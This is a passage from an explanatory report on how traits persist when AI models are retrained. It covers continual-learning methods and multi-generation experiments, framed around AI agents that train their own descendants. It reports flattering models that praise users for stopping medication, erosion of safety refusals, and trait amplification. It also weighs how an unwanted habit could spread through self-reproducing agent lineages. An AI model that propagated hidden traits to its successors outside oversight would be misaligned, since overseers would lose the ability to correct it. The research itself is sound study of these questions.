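In all nine pairs, accuracy on the first task fell more when it was the safety task than when it was the other task. The average drop was 17.9 percentage points for safety tasks and 3.8 points for science or common-sense tasks. The drops for safety tasks ranged from 0.8 to 46.9 points.

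Ung and colleagues found that the loss curved more sharply after training on two of the three safety tasks than after training on the science and common-sense tasks. Across the tasks, this curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting. Fine-tuning on science and common sense may also have added less that could be forgotten, because the model had already learned a good deal of both in pretraining. If so, the result fits the other evidence that later training does less damage to what a model knew before fine-tuning.

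The losses varied even within a single safety task. In the worst case, the model's ability to recognise toxic statements about one group of people fell about 10 points more than the average drop across all groups. A descendant can therefore lose an important part of a broad trait even if the trait looks well preserved on average.

### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Only some of these studies changed how a model learned a trait while keeping everything else the same.

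| Comparison | What else differed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Music in pretraining or only later, one pass in total | Skill at music before the chemistry | Controlled test of timing |
| Ordinary pretraining data or extra good examples | Nothing intended | Controlled test of pretraining data, but not against the same examples in fine-tuning |
| Safety data from different points in pretraining | Total amount of safety data | Partly controlled |
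| Safety training before or after other tasks | Which kind of task the model could forget | Controlled for order, but not for the trait |
| Edited or pretrained facts | Truth, variety of wording and location in the network | Suggestive |
| Persona directions during and after pretraining | No comparison with directions from fine-tuning | Suggestive |

The case for earlier training is strongest for music, where the amount of data was equal. Larger amounts can also help. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by a team at DatologyAI, describes mixing specialist data into pretraining and repeating it, often 10 to 50 times. After further fine-tuning on the same data, these models had 0.8% to 2.0% lower loss on the specialist subject than models trained on the data only in fine-tuning. They also forgot less general text. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also found that introducing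 specialist data early reduced this forgetting. Neither result shows how well the specialist knowledge survives training for a different job.

The effect of variety is harder to judge, because pretrained facts differ from edited ones in many ways. The best evidence that variety makes traits last longer comes from Huang, Chen and Dong's experiments, in which models learned all their refusals by fine-tuning and more varied wording made the refusals last longer. Breadth could make a trait more or less durable. The good examples in Tice and colleagues' pretraining data improved behaviour in scenarios that none of the added documents covered, reducing bad choices from 40% to 6% before post-training. Such a general disposition may have more support inside the model, but more kinds of later training can also oppose it.

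### What this leaves for selection

An agent would need a lot of computing power to give its descendants a trait through pretraining. Each model that Tice and colleagues pretrained took about 20,000 hours on H100s, which are powerful AI chips. The added documents were only 1% of the data but contained about 5.5 billion tokens, while 5,000 insurance letters of 300 tokens each contain 1.5 million. An agent with little computing power would have to rely on brief fine-tuning, which seems to produce less durable traits.

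A trait that the original developer put into pretraining might last much longer, but every agent descended from that base model would start with it, so selection couldn't favour carriers until some agents had lost it. If carriers leave 20% more offspring than other agents and always pass the trait on, their share of the population rises by less than 0.2 percentage points in a generation when 1% of agents have lost the trait, compared with 4.5 points when half have. Traits that fade would therefore give selection much more variation to act on than traits that last.

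This inference assumes that the population has a single base model. If half the agents descend from one developer's model and half from another's, a durable trait can differ between the two lineages. With a 20% advantage and perfect transmission, the favoured lineage would grow from half the population to 99% in about 25 generations. Everything else its base model passed on would spread too, including useless or mildly harmful traits. Selection could only favour one base model over another, so it couldn't combine the best traits of each.

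Fine-tuned traits may also differ in how much they build on pretraining. Suppose familiarity protected habits as much as it protected instruction examples in OLMo 2, so that retraining removed an unfamiliar habit from 40% of carriers' offspring but a familiar one from 10%. For the unfamiliar habit to persist, its carriers would have to reproduce 1.67 times as fast as other agents, compared with 1.11 times for the familiar one. Caution about payouts could be a familiar habit, because pretraining data probably includes a great deal about insurance and broken promises, while writing verse about lighthouses in business letters is probably an unfamiliar one.

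An agent may also be able to make the effects of brief fine-tuning last longer. Feng and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it can't depend too heavily on any one part. In their 1-billion-parameter models, using dropout while teaching the music improved later retention even without early exposure. But when they combined dropout with early exposure, many settings made the models worse at general text.

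In the same study, the ranking of training methods appeared within the first 6% of the final fine-tuning stage and stayed the same to the end. An agent could therefore train several possible parents, try each on a small part of the next job, and keep the one whose traits lasted best.

No experiment covered here compared how many descendants kept the same habit when their ancestors learned it through brief fine-tuning and when they learned it through pretraining. A direct test could teach the payout habit to one group of models with a few hundred fine-tuning examples, to another in the last tenth of pretraining, and to a third throughout pretraining. Researchers would adjust the training until all three groups declined equally often and with equal confidence, then train 20 descendants from each group on accounts. If the transmission rates were about the same, a small training budget would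 be much less of an obstacle to passing on a new trait.

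## Techniques that protect earlier training

Early exposure and dropout strengthen a trait before the next round of training begins, but most methods for preventing forgetting act during that round. While training the bookkeeper, the letter-writer could penalise changes to the weights that the payout habit depends on, mix old letters in with the accounts, or confine the new training to a separate set of weights. Researchers call this work continual learning. Most of its methods protect only what the trainer has stored or measured, so a trait nobody has noticed may get no protection.

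### Penalties on important weights

The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived it from Bayes' rule. Suppose a model learns task A from data D_A and then task B from separate data D_B. The log-probability of the weights θ given all the data is

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B)

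The first term on the right is the negative loss on task B, and the last doesn't depend on the weights. All the relevant information about task A is therefore in the middle term, the log-probability of each setting of the weights after task A.

Nobody can calculate that term exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace it with a bell curve centred on θ*, the weights at the end of task A. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, which turns the middle term into a constant minus ½ Σ F_i(θ_i − θ*_i)². The importance F_i is high if a small change in weight i would noticeably change the model's answers on task A. It comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, and a trainer can estimate it by averaging squared gradients over some old examples. Reversing the signs, and adding a number λ for how much the old task matters, gives the loss that EWC minimises:

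L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i(θ_i − θ*_i)²

For example, suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1 after task A, with importances of 10 and 0.1. The new task's loss is half the sum of the squared weights, so it pulls both towards 0 with a curvature of 1. If λ is 1, each weight stops where the two slopes cancel:

θ + F(θ − 1) = 0, so θ = F/(1 + F)

The important weight ends at 0.91 and the unimportant one at 0.09. The old loss rises by 0.08, compared with 5.05 if both weights had gone to 0, and the new loss falls from 1 to 0.42. Spreading the same total penalty equally over the two weights does worse on both tasks. Both weights stop at 0.83, the old loss rises by 0.14, and the new loss falls only to 0.70.

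Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same contrast in networks that learned to read handwritten digits. Each task shuffled the pixels of every image in a new fixed order. Ordinary training quickly destroyed the first task. An equal penalty on every weight preserved much of it but kept the network from learning the second task properly, while EWC allowed both. They also trained networks on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 to 1, where 1 meant human level. Without EWC, the total score across the ten games stayed below 1; with it, the networks learned several games. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found much less forgetting on digits with EWC, but slightly less efficient learning.

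Protection gets harder as tasks accumulate. If each of nine earlier tasks gives a weight an importance of 1, a tenth task with a curvature of 1 can move that weight only a tenth of the way to the value it needs. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the original derivation covers only two tasks, and that critics have questioned its use for more. One problem is that adding a separate penalty after each task can count earlier tasks twice. Suppose task A needs a weight to be 1, task B needs it to be 0, and both have an importance of 1. Training on B with the penalty for A leaves the weight at 0.5, the best compromise. If the trainer then keeps the penalty centred on 1 and adds another centred on 0.5, together they pull the weight towards 0.75. A single penalty centred on 0.5, with an importance of 2, avoids this.

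Ramasesh and colleagues found that 200 examples were enough to estimate the importance values for small image networks. Storage is the larger burden, because EWC needs an old value and an importance value for every weight. At 16 bits each, these take up 32 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

Results in language models have been uneven. Yang and colleagues repeated their experiment on lost answers with several protective methods, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. EWC reduced the share of known common-sense answers that the model lost from 19.8% to 8.5%, but increased the share of science answers lost from 9.3% to 17.2%. A different value of λ might have done better, but choosing λ well requires a test of what one hopes to protect.

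### Replay of old examples

Replay mixes examples from earlier training into the new data. If a share p of the examples are old, the loss becomes

L = (1 − p) L_new + p L_old

The loss now also rises when the model answers old letters badly.

A small share of old data can be enough. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, with up to 5% pretraining data in the mixture. They recommend 1% as a rule of thumb, since it largely prevented forgetting and had little effect on the new task. They estimate the rise in the model's loss on pretraining text as

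A D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

Here D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters except p are constants fitted for each kind of text. In the formula, replay has the same effect as making the model larger. For a collection of company emails, B is 1,560, so 1% replay reduces forgetting as much as using a model 16.6 times the size. The fitted constants imply that 1% replay removes 96% of the first part of the formula for mathematics problems, 73% for the emails and 51% for Wikipedia articles. Replay does not change the constant E, which is about 0.05.

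Replay can also help a model learn the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* reports that replay made new examples up to 1.87 times as useful in 150-million-parameter models and improved an 8-billion-parameter model's success at navigating websites by 4.5%. Feng and colleagues also found that replaying general text while a model learned music or instructions helped it keep that learning when it later trained on something else.

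All three studies replayed general text. The payout habit came from letters, so replaying only pretraining data doesn't reinforce it and might even weaken it by strengthening the original model's way of writing. To protect the habit, the trainer would have to keep some letters. If the bookkeeper trains on 10,000 examples and 1% are old letters, and one letter in five concerns a claim, about 20 of the 100 letters will exercise the payout habit. If only one letter in 1,000 mentions a lighthouse, the sample will probably include none that exercise the habit of replying to those letters in verse. If the 100 examples are split evenly among ten earlier jobs, each job gets ten.

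### Replay without stored data

A language model can write its own replay data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a tiny model to add numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them and add them modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model lost each skill when training on the next one began. In a second run, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks. When they mixed these examples into the training, the model forgot none of its earlier skills.

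They also compared two ways of using such text. A trainer can treat it as ordinary training data, or penalise the KL divergence between the frozen copy's predictions and the new model's. Suppose the frozen letter-writer gives a refusal 95% probability and a promise 5%. Ordinary training on one sample pushes the new model towards whichever reply the copy wrote, while the KL penalty uses both probabilities. On text the copy wrote, the two methods have the same effect on average, but the KL penalty is less noisy and worked better.

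For a more realistic test, Marek and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They generated replay text by giving the model only the marker that opens a document. It wrote what looked like pretraining data, including the start of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and Python code. A KL penalty on this text almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary training on another developer's pretraining data made forgetting worse, probably because the model had to learn the style of unfamiliar text.

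These samples don't look like conversations, which is a drawback for preserving fine-tuned traits. A letter-writing agent that generates text this way might produce few letters about claims. The three tests also measured knowledge, not habits. The tiny model's replay did cover its fine-tuned skills, but there the trainer could request each skill by its label. To do the same, an agent would need information about what its ancestors had learned.

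Replay also fails when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with only 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, until it had little capacity left. It could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. With a strong penalty on forgetting, small or heavily trained models sometimes failed to reach the target on the new task even after 100 passes through the data. A lineage that keeps adding skills to a model of fixed size might eventually run out of capacity too, though most of these experiments added only one new task.

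### Distillation from the model itself

The KL penalty is a form of distillation in which an older copy teaches the new model to preserve its behaviour. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, also use the model as its own teacher, but to teach the new task. The student answers a question x without help. The teacher is the same model, or a running average of its recent versions, with a worked example c added to its prompt. Training reduces the difference between their output probabilities:

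KL(π(y | x) ‖ π(y | x, c))

The student gradually learns to answer without the example the way the teacher answers with it. If the letter-writer taught the bookkeeper this way, the letter-writer's answers about accounts would probably still be in short sentences, whereas an accountant's might not be.

In a self-distillation study, Qwen 2.5 7B chose the right software tool for 42% of requests by itself and for all of them with an example in the prompt. Its outputs with the example stayed fairly close to its usual ones, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In another experiment, one model was trained on tool use, science and medical questions in turn. It kept each skill while learning the next when trained with self-distillation, but with SFT each skill declined as soon as training moved on.

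The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It did worse than SFT in a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too poor at learning from examples in a prompt to be a good teacher. Students also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from a teacher that had a text in its prompt, even though they had none themselves. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the training mostly fixed this. In a lineage, such a phrase would be a new trait passed on unintentionally.

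A related self-distillation method, which uses feedback instead of worked examples, failed over a longer training sequence. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced the method and reported that it balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a widely used form of RL, in a test that involved training on one set of coding problems. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. In the first stage, self-distillation raised the mathematics score from 33% to 56%, while GRPO raised it to 45%. By the end of the sequence, the self-distilled model's mathematics score had fallen to 34%, and its tool-use score was 10%, down from 49% before training. The model trained with GRPO ended above the starting model in every category.

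In another version, which replaced 5% of the teacher with the current student at every step, performance collapsed to near zero after the third stage. At that rate, less than half of the original teacher remains after 14 steps, so the teacher can't keep the student close to its starting point for long. An odd phrase that the student picks up can enter the teacher and return to the student as a training target. But the model that lost its mathematical ability had a frozen teacher, so a drifting teacher can't fully explain the losses. Wang and colleagues suggest that correcting every token reinforces incidental habits along with useful ones. They also measured larger changes in the weights and outputs than GRPO produced.

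### Keeping updates out of the way

Gradient projection removes the part of each training step that would damage an old task. If g_new and g_old are the gradients of the new and old losses, the trainer replaces g_new with

g_new − [(g_new · g_old) / (g_old · g_old)] g_old

In the earlier two-weight example, g_old was (2, 0) and g_new was (−0.8, −1). Projection changes the new gradient to (0, −1), so the step moves only the second weight and, to a first approximation, doesn't change the old loss. If the model had learned the old task perfectly, g_old would be zero, and this version would remove nothing until training had already made the model worse at the old task.

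Yang and colleagues compared two methods of this kind, OGD and A-GEM, with several others. They also tested GPM, which stores a summary of the directions that earlier tasks used, and their own method, CPL, which compares the two gradients weight by weight and freezes every weight on which they conflict. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on general-knowledge questions:

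| Method | New answers learned, out of 678 | Known answers lost, out of 877 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 168 | 188 |
| Low-rank adapter | 168 | 176 |
| EWC | 164 | 178 |
| GPM | 165 | 153 |
| OGD | 128 | 6 |
| A-GEM | 129 | 4 |
| CPL | 168 | 0 |

The three methods that nearly eliminated forgetting all used gradients from the known questions. With CPL, the model also forgot almost nothing when it trained on four datasets in sequence, in each of four orders. However, the test favours these methods, because the questions they protected were also the ones Yang and colleagues used to measure forgetting.

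Strict projection leaves less room for learning as protected tasks accumulate. In a model with two weights, protecting two independent directions rules out all further change. Large models have far more directions, and Yang and colleagues found that training on one dataset with CPL didn't use up the weights available for learning the other datasets.

Another version, O-LoRA, gives each task an adapter whose changes are at right angles to those of earlier adapters. Bach and colleagues tested it on a sequence of four tasks. It had the best average task score of any method they tried with Llama 3.1 8B but the worst with Qwen 2.5 7B, where scores on earlier tasks fell by 8.8 points, compared with 1.7 under ordinary training.

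### Separate and sparse weights

A trainer can avoid overwriting old weights altogether by freezing them and training a separate adapter for each new job. If the letter-writer learned bookkeeping this way, removing the bookkeeping adapter would restore the letter-writer exactly as it was. With the adapter attached, however, the agent might still promise payouts. It would also need to choose the right adapter for every request from a growing collection.

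If the trainer merges the adapter into the main weights, the adapter protects earlier learning only by limiting how those weights can change. Studies disagree about how much this helps. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its average score on four general tests fell from 0.62 to 0.14 when they updated all the weights, but stayed at 0.62 with a low-rank adapter. The adapter did slightly worse on the new task (0.87 against 0.89). In Yang and colleagues' results above, an adapter that learned as much as ordinary fine-tuning forgot nearly as much, and on medical questions it forgot more. Marek and colleagues found that an adapter learned less and forgot more in a model with 205 million parameters.

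The findings may differ partly because a low rank limits how many directions the weights can move in, but not how far they move or whether those directions are the most damaging ones. Huang, Cheng and Wang's full fine-tuning was also unusually destructive. It left the model with a score of zero on programming, so almost any restriction would have looked good by comparison.

They also tried undoing part of the training afterwards. In their models, they could reset 90% of the changed weights to their old values without harming the new task, but much of the forgetting remained until they reset even more. Their solution was to score each change as

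|ΔW| − average|W| × |ΔW| / |W|

and keep only the changes with the highest scores. W is the old weight and ΔW the change to it. Suppose the average weight has a size of 0.02. A change of 0.001 scores 0.0006 if the old weight was 0.05, but −0.001 if it was 0.01. The rule therefore favours large changes to weights that were already large. On the sentence task, it brought the general score back to 0.62 and kept the new score at 0.90. It needs no old data, only the old weights.

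Sparse memory methods limit which parts of a model change during training. They give the model a layer with a large table of memory slots. Each input uses only a few slots, and training updates only the slots most relevant to the new data. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports that this taught models new facts with much less forgetting than either full fine-tuning or low-rank adapters. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such layers to already pretrained models. Full fine-tuning taught these models little and badly damaged their mathematics, while sparse updates taught them quickly and caused very little forgetting. The choice of slots still involved a trade-off between learning and retention, which varied with the task. Facts suit this approach because each one can occupy a few slots, but a habit that affects every sentence may not fit so easily.

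### What each method must carry forward

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists practical obstacles to using these techniques with language models. Old data may be unavailable, penalties add storage and computation, and methods that use separate weights often need components built for each task. If an agent handed over only its current weights, its descendants would be unable to use several of these methods.

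| Method | What the trainer must keep | Main cost | As tasks accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Old weights and an importance value for each | Two extra numbers per weight | Important weights become harder to change |
| Replay of stored examples | A sample of old data | Extra training, often about 1% | Each old job gets a smaller share of a fixed sample |
| Replay of generated examples | A frozen copy of the parent and a way to prompt for old behaviour | Generating text and running the copy | Errors in one copy's examples can pass to the next, and the model may run out of capacity |
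| Self-distillation | A teacher copy and examples of the new task | About 2.5 times the computation of SFT | Worked over three skills, but a related method failed over four domains |
| Gradient projection | Old examples or stored gradients | Extra memory and gradient calculations | Fewer directions remain free |
| A separate adapter for each job | Every adapter and a rule for choosing one | Small files, plus the choice for each request | Old adapters stay intact, but the collection grows |
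| Sparse memory | A record of which slots matter for general use | A model with memory layers | New tasks increasingly compete for slots |

Memory use and running time differ even among methods that keep similar information. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues measured peak memory of 29.5 gigabytes for EWC, 20.6 for A-GEM and 16.3 for CPL. GPM used 14.9 gigabytes but took more than twice as long per pass as A-GEM.

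### Traits that nobody chose to protect

Protection meant for something else can also preserve a trait the trainer hasn't noticed. This can happen when the trait shares weights with a protected skill. In the EWC example, the important weight kept 91% of its old value and the other kept 9%, so a trait that depended on the first weight would mostly survive, even if the trainer had calculated the importances from arithmetic tests alone. A trait can also share examples with a protected one. If the trainer replays old letters to preserve short sentences, and some of those letters concern claims, the replay will preserve the payout habit too.

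Bach and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence on dispositions. They looked for ways to preserve refusals when the trainer has no safety examples to add. Because examples with large gradients had damaged refusals most, their own method trains only on those with mid-sized gradients. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over a sequence of training on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension:

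| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty towards the original model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Randomly selected examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Examples with mid-sized gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

EWC, which is designed to protect skills, more than halved the damage to refusals in one model but barely helped in the other two. On a second set of harmful requests, Llama did slightly worse with EWC than without it. The KL penalty did almost nothing, perhaps because it compared the models' outputs on ordinary training examples, few of which call for a refusal. O-LoRA protected refusals in all three models, including the one where it failed to protect earlier tasks. The figures varied widely between stages of training, so small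 differences in the table mean little.

Selecting examples by gradient size worked best and required nothing from earlier training, though it increased computation by 51%. Random selection also helped, so some of the benefit may come from training on less data. Bach and colleagues designed the method after studying which examples damaged refusals, so the results don't show that it protects traits in general.

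Shenfeld and colleagues found a clearer case of a habit surviving training that contained no examples of it. They took a model that normally reasons at length and trained it on medical questions paired only with answers. Under SFT, its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and its accuracy fell from 31% to 24%. With self-distillation, where the teacher was the same model and still reasoned at length, responses averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 44%.

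Yang and colleagues tested more directly whether protection extends to knowledge that was not selected for it. They divided the questions a model could already answer into two parts, protected one and counted losses in the other. On general-knowledge questions, the model lost 26.0% of the unprotected answers under ordinary training, 14.4% when the trainer replayed the protected part and 10.9% with CPL. The model also learned less with replay, which could explain some of replay's benefit, but it learned as much with CPL as under ordinary training. The two parts came from the same test, so they had the same format and similar content. A change of wording alone weakened the protection. When they protected answers under two phrasings of the instructions and tested them under two others, the model still lost 98 answers with CPL, compared with 263 under ordinary training.

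Even with this partial protection, losses over many rounds are large. If a trait survived each round independently, at the same rate as those unprotected answers, then after ten rounds 5% of descendants would still have it with ordinary training, 21% with replay and 32% with CPL. If a generation took ten such rounds, agents with the trait would have to reproduce 3.2 times as fast as other agents for it to spread, even with CPL.

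## Traits followed over many generations

The last calculation projected ten rounds of loss from one measured round, which assumes that every round does equal damage. Several experiments in 2026 tested this assumption by following traits down chains of six or more generations. In most of them, each child started from an untouched model and learned from its parent's outputs, so they tested inheritance through data. The bookkeeper inherits through weights, and there is much less evidence on long chains of that kind.

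### Models trained on their predecessors' words

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, trained each seed model to have one of seven traits, then trained each later model on its predecessor's outputs. The traits were a mystical, gushing tone (which they call bliss), superstitious optimism about luck, hopelessness, flattery, contempt for human nature, pessimism about shares in the chip company NVIDIA, and misalignment (here, giving risky financial advice). GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait for both the trait and coherence, on a scale of 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if its score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points higher than in the seed model.

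| Training loop | What each model learns from | Starting weights | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Its predecessor's answers to requests for advice | Original model | Trait holds steady or fades |
| Document training | Its predecessor's free-form documents | Original model | Trait holds steady or fades |
| DPO, restarted | A preference for its predecessor's answers over the original model's | Original model | Trait holds steady or fades |
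| DPO, continued | The same kind of preference | Predecessor | Trait often grows |

In the standard SFT and document loops, only text passes from one generation to the next, and the amount of text made a large difference. When each generation wrote 250 or 1,000 answers, the bliss score stayed roughly constant. When the seed model was also trained on enough examples, the trait lasted at least 20 generations.

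The results were erratic when each generation wrote only a few dozen answers. The descendants of a seed model trained on 24 examples of optimism about luck became increasingly superstitious when each generation wrote 30 or 40 answers. When the seed model was trained on 26 examples, the trait had almost vanished by the sixth generation.

Amplification was rare in the document loop, occurring in 12 of 270 trials. It was also hard to repeat. Roe and colleagues reran several SFT cases with new random seeds. When they reused the same seed model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, 36 of which involved hopelessness. When they retrained the seed model too, the trait grew in only 1 of 170 runs, partly because the seed model was hard to reproduce. For hopelessness, increasing the number of training examples from 14 to 16 raised the seed model's score from about 5% to about 40%, so many of the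 retrained seed models probably had almost no trait to amplify.

Models in which a trait grew under SFT or document training usually became less coherent. The most superstitious models replied almost entirely in emojis, and some of the hopeless models repeated apologies. Agents like these would get little work, so selection would probably remove them. Flattery was more worrying because some models that became more flattering stayed fluent while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

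Traits grew reliably only when DPO continued from the predecessor's weights. Each round trained the model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, and penalized it for moving too far from that predecessor. The penalty therefore limited each step but not the total distance from the original. For example, if a model shows a trait in 10% of its answers and each round doubles the odds, the trait appears in 78% of answers after five rounds that build on one another. If every round starts again from the original model, the trait never appears in more than 18%.

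Bliss and optimism about luck grew strongly, contempt for humans grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became very short. When DPO restarted from the original model each time, traits grew only with one aggressive combination of settings, and even then they stopped growing after the second generation.

Continuing from the predecessor's weights doesn't always amplify a trait. Roe and colleagues found no amplification in a document loop that continued from those weights. In an SFT loop for hopelessness, continuing produced about the same mix of growth and collapse as restarting. The growth under DPO therefore seems to need both continued weights and a repeated contrast with an older model.

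These results are encouraging for a trait's survival, but the training loops gave the traits constant opportunities to appear. The researchers chose open-ended requests for advice partly because many traits can show in the answers. Traits would have similar opportunities in a line of agents that write letters about claims and learn from one another's letters, but not in a bookkeeping agent trained on accounts.

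### A preference passed on through numbers

Parents can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that this has not worked when parent and child come from different original models. An agent that trains copies of its own original model would avoid this limitation. The paper also calls for research on whether such traits survive repeated distillation.

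*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed one such trait for ten generations in three separate lineages. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct to name the owl when asked to choose an animal. They then had the model continue 30,000 short sequences of numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything but digits and punctuation. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, had that copy continue number sequences in turn, and repeated the process for each new generation.

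The first model in each lineage mentioned owls in every test. Its child mentioned them in 55.6% of tests on average, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model, before fine-tuning, never mentioned them in 300 tests. If every generation had lost the same share of the trait as the first child did, only 0.3% would have remained by the tenth.

That first loss was unusual because only that step changed the training data from text about owls to numbers. But the later losses also seem to have slowed. Average retention per generation was 86% between the first and fifth generations and 93% between the fifth and tenth. Vo and colleagues warn that the behavioural results are too noisy to show the shape of the decline, so it is unclear whether the trait would eventually disappear or level off.

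After ten generations, the three lineages ended at 20%, 18% and 25%, which looks more like steady fading than all-or-none inheritance. All three still had the trait if the threshold is 10%, but none did if it is 50%.

However, whether the trait was passed on at all could depend on the first parent. Vo and colleagues trained eight first-generation parents that differed only in their random seeds. All eight mentioned owls in every test, but the share of their number answers that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. A parent that answered mostly in words left its child very little to train on, and the trait died out in that lineage. The researchers chose two of their three main lineages because they yielded a lot of usable data, so the results don't provide a transmission rate for a typical parent.

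The researchers also found signs of a latent trait. All the children had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. Without it, the first models in the three lineages still mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of tests, but the tenth generation mentioned them in none of 180. The tenth generation's internal activity had still shifted in the same direction as that of models trained directly on owls. When the researchers added this shift to the original model's activity, that model mentioned owls in up to 19% of tests without the system prompt. They did not test whether a model that never mentions owls under its usual prompt can still pass the preference on.

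### How rare behaviour disappears by chance

The risk that a rare trait will be missing from a child's training data adds up over many generations. Gilestro describes this with a standard model from population genetics, in which each generation is a random sample of the one before. Biologists call the resulting changes genetic drift.

In the simplest version, which is a simulation and not a trained network, the parent produces different behaviours with fixed probabilities. The child sees n of the parent's outputs and copies the frequencies it observes. Diversity, H, is the chance that two random outputs show different behaviours. If it starts at H₀, its expected value after t generations is

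H₀(1 − 1/n)^t

Suppose each new letter-writing agent learns from 200 of its parent's letters, and the first agent puts verse in 1% of its letters. After ten generations, expected diversity is still 95% of its original level, but about 70% of such lineages will have lost the verse. There is a 13% chance that the first 200 letters already contain none.

Verse still appears in 1% of letters on average across all lineages, because the lineages that kept it now use it in more than 3% on average. Drift therefore creates differences between lineages that selection could act on. But a lineage that has lost verse can't recover it from its own letters, because a child in this simulation never does anything its parent didn't do.

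Real networks don't copy so exactly. Gilestro found that two kinds of small sequence-generating network gave some probability to outputs they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than the simulation predicts. An image-generating network did the opposite and exaggerated whatever was common. It began with 30 kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three thicknesses), and after 15 generations of training on its own drawings, it produced only one kind.

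Fresh examples from outside the lineage can prevent these losses. If a behaviour has frequency p in the outside source, the chance that at least one of m fresh examples contains it is about

1 − e^(−mp)

If every generation's training data includes 100 of the first letter-writer's letters, the chance that at least one contains verse is 63%. With 300 letters, it is 95%. The chance depends on the number of old letters, not their percentage of the training set. Even when verse is included, the child may not keep a behaviour that appears only once or twice in its training data.

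Far fewer examples are enough to preserve overall diversity. In the simulation, ten examples per generation keep diversity at about 95% of the source's level, even if the rest of the training set is enormous. But ten letters have only about a 10% chance of including any verse, so a lineage can score well on overall diversity while losing a particular rare habit. Among the trained networks, the image generator kept all 30 kinds of digit when real digits made up about 10% of each generation's data.

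Drift may also explain some of the erratic results in Roe and colleagues' smallest experiments. A sample of 30 answers can easily contain unusually many or few examples of a trait, while a sample of 1,000 will usually be close to the parent's average. The researchers didn't test for drift, and it can't be the whole explanation because it is as likely to weaken a trait as to strengthen it.

### Merging with an ancestor

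A lineage can also try to recover lost traits by averaging its weights with an ancestor's stored weights. Gilestro tested this in real language models, using the lines of adapters that learned six skills over six generations. Lines that never merged ended with an average accuracy of 0.80 across the six skills. The average was 0.66 for lines that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier, and 0.27 for lines that merged in every generation with a contemporary from another line.

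Merging an agent with an ancestor is safer than merging it with a contemporary, probably because the ancestor shares its descendant's ways of answering and lacks only the newest skills. But it still did more harm than good in this experiment. All the lines replayed old examples, so they had forgotten little that an ancestor could restore. The experiment did not test whether merging would help a line without replay, such as one that had lost the payout habit after several unrelated jobs.

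### Heredity through a copied text

A lineage can pass on traits far more faithfully when it copies a text. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built tiny models that each memorise one computer program. When prompted, a model writes out its program. Running that program creates a new model with random weights and trains it to memorise the same text. Mistakes made in writing out the program become mutations.

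The first program was 1,791 characters long. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the model's 20 attempts were exact copies, and every mistake in the others broke the program. To see whether a harmless change could be inherited, Hintze added about 1,000 characters of comments, which have no effect when the program runs. In one working child, the word "ever" had become "evs." in a comment. All 20 of that child's children had the change, and so did all 20 children of one of them. Forty successes in forty attempts are compatible with a true transmission rate as low as about 93%, which would still be high enough for a trait with an 8% reproductive advantage to spread.

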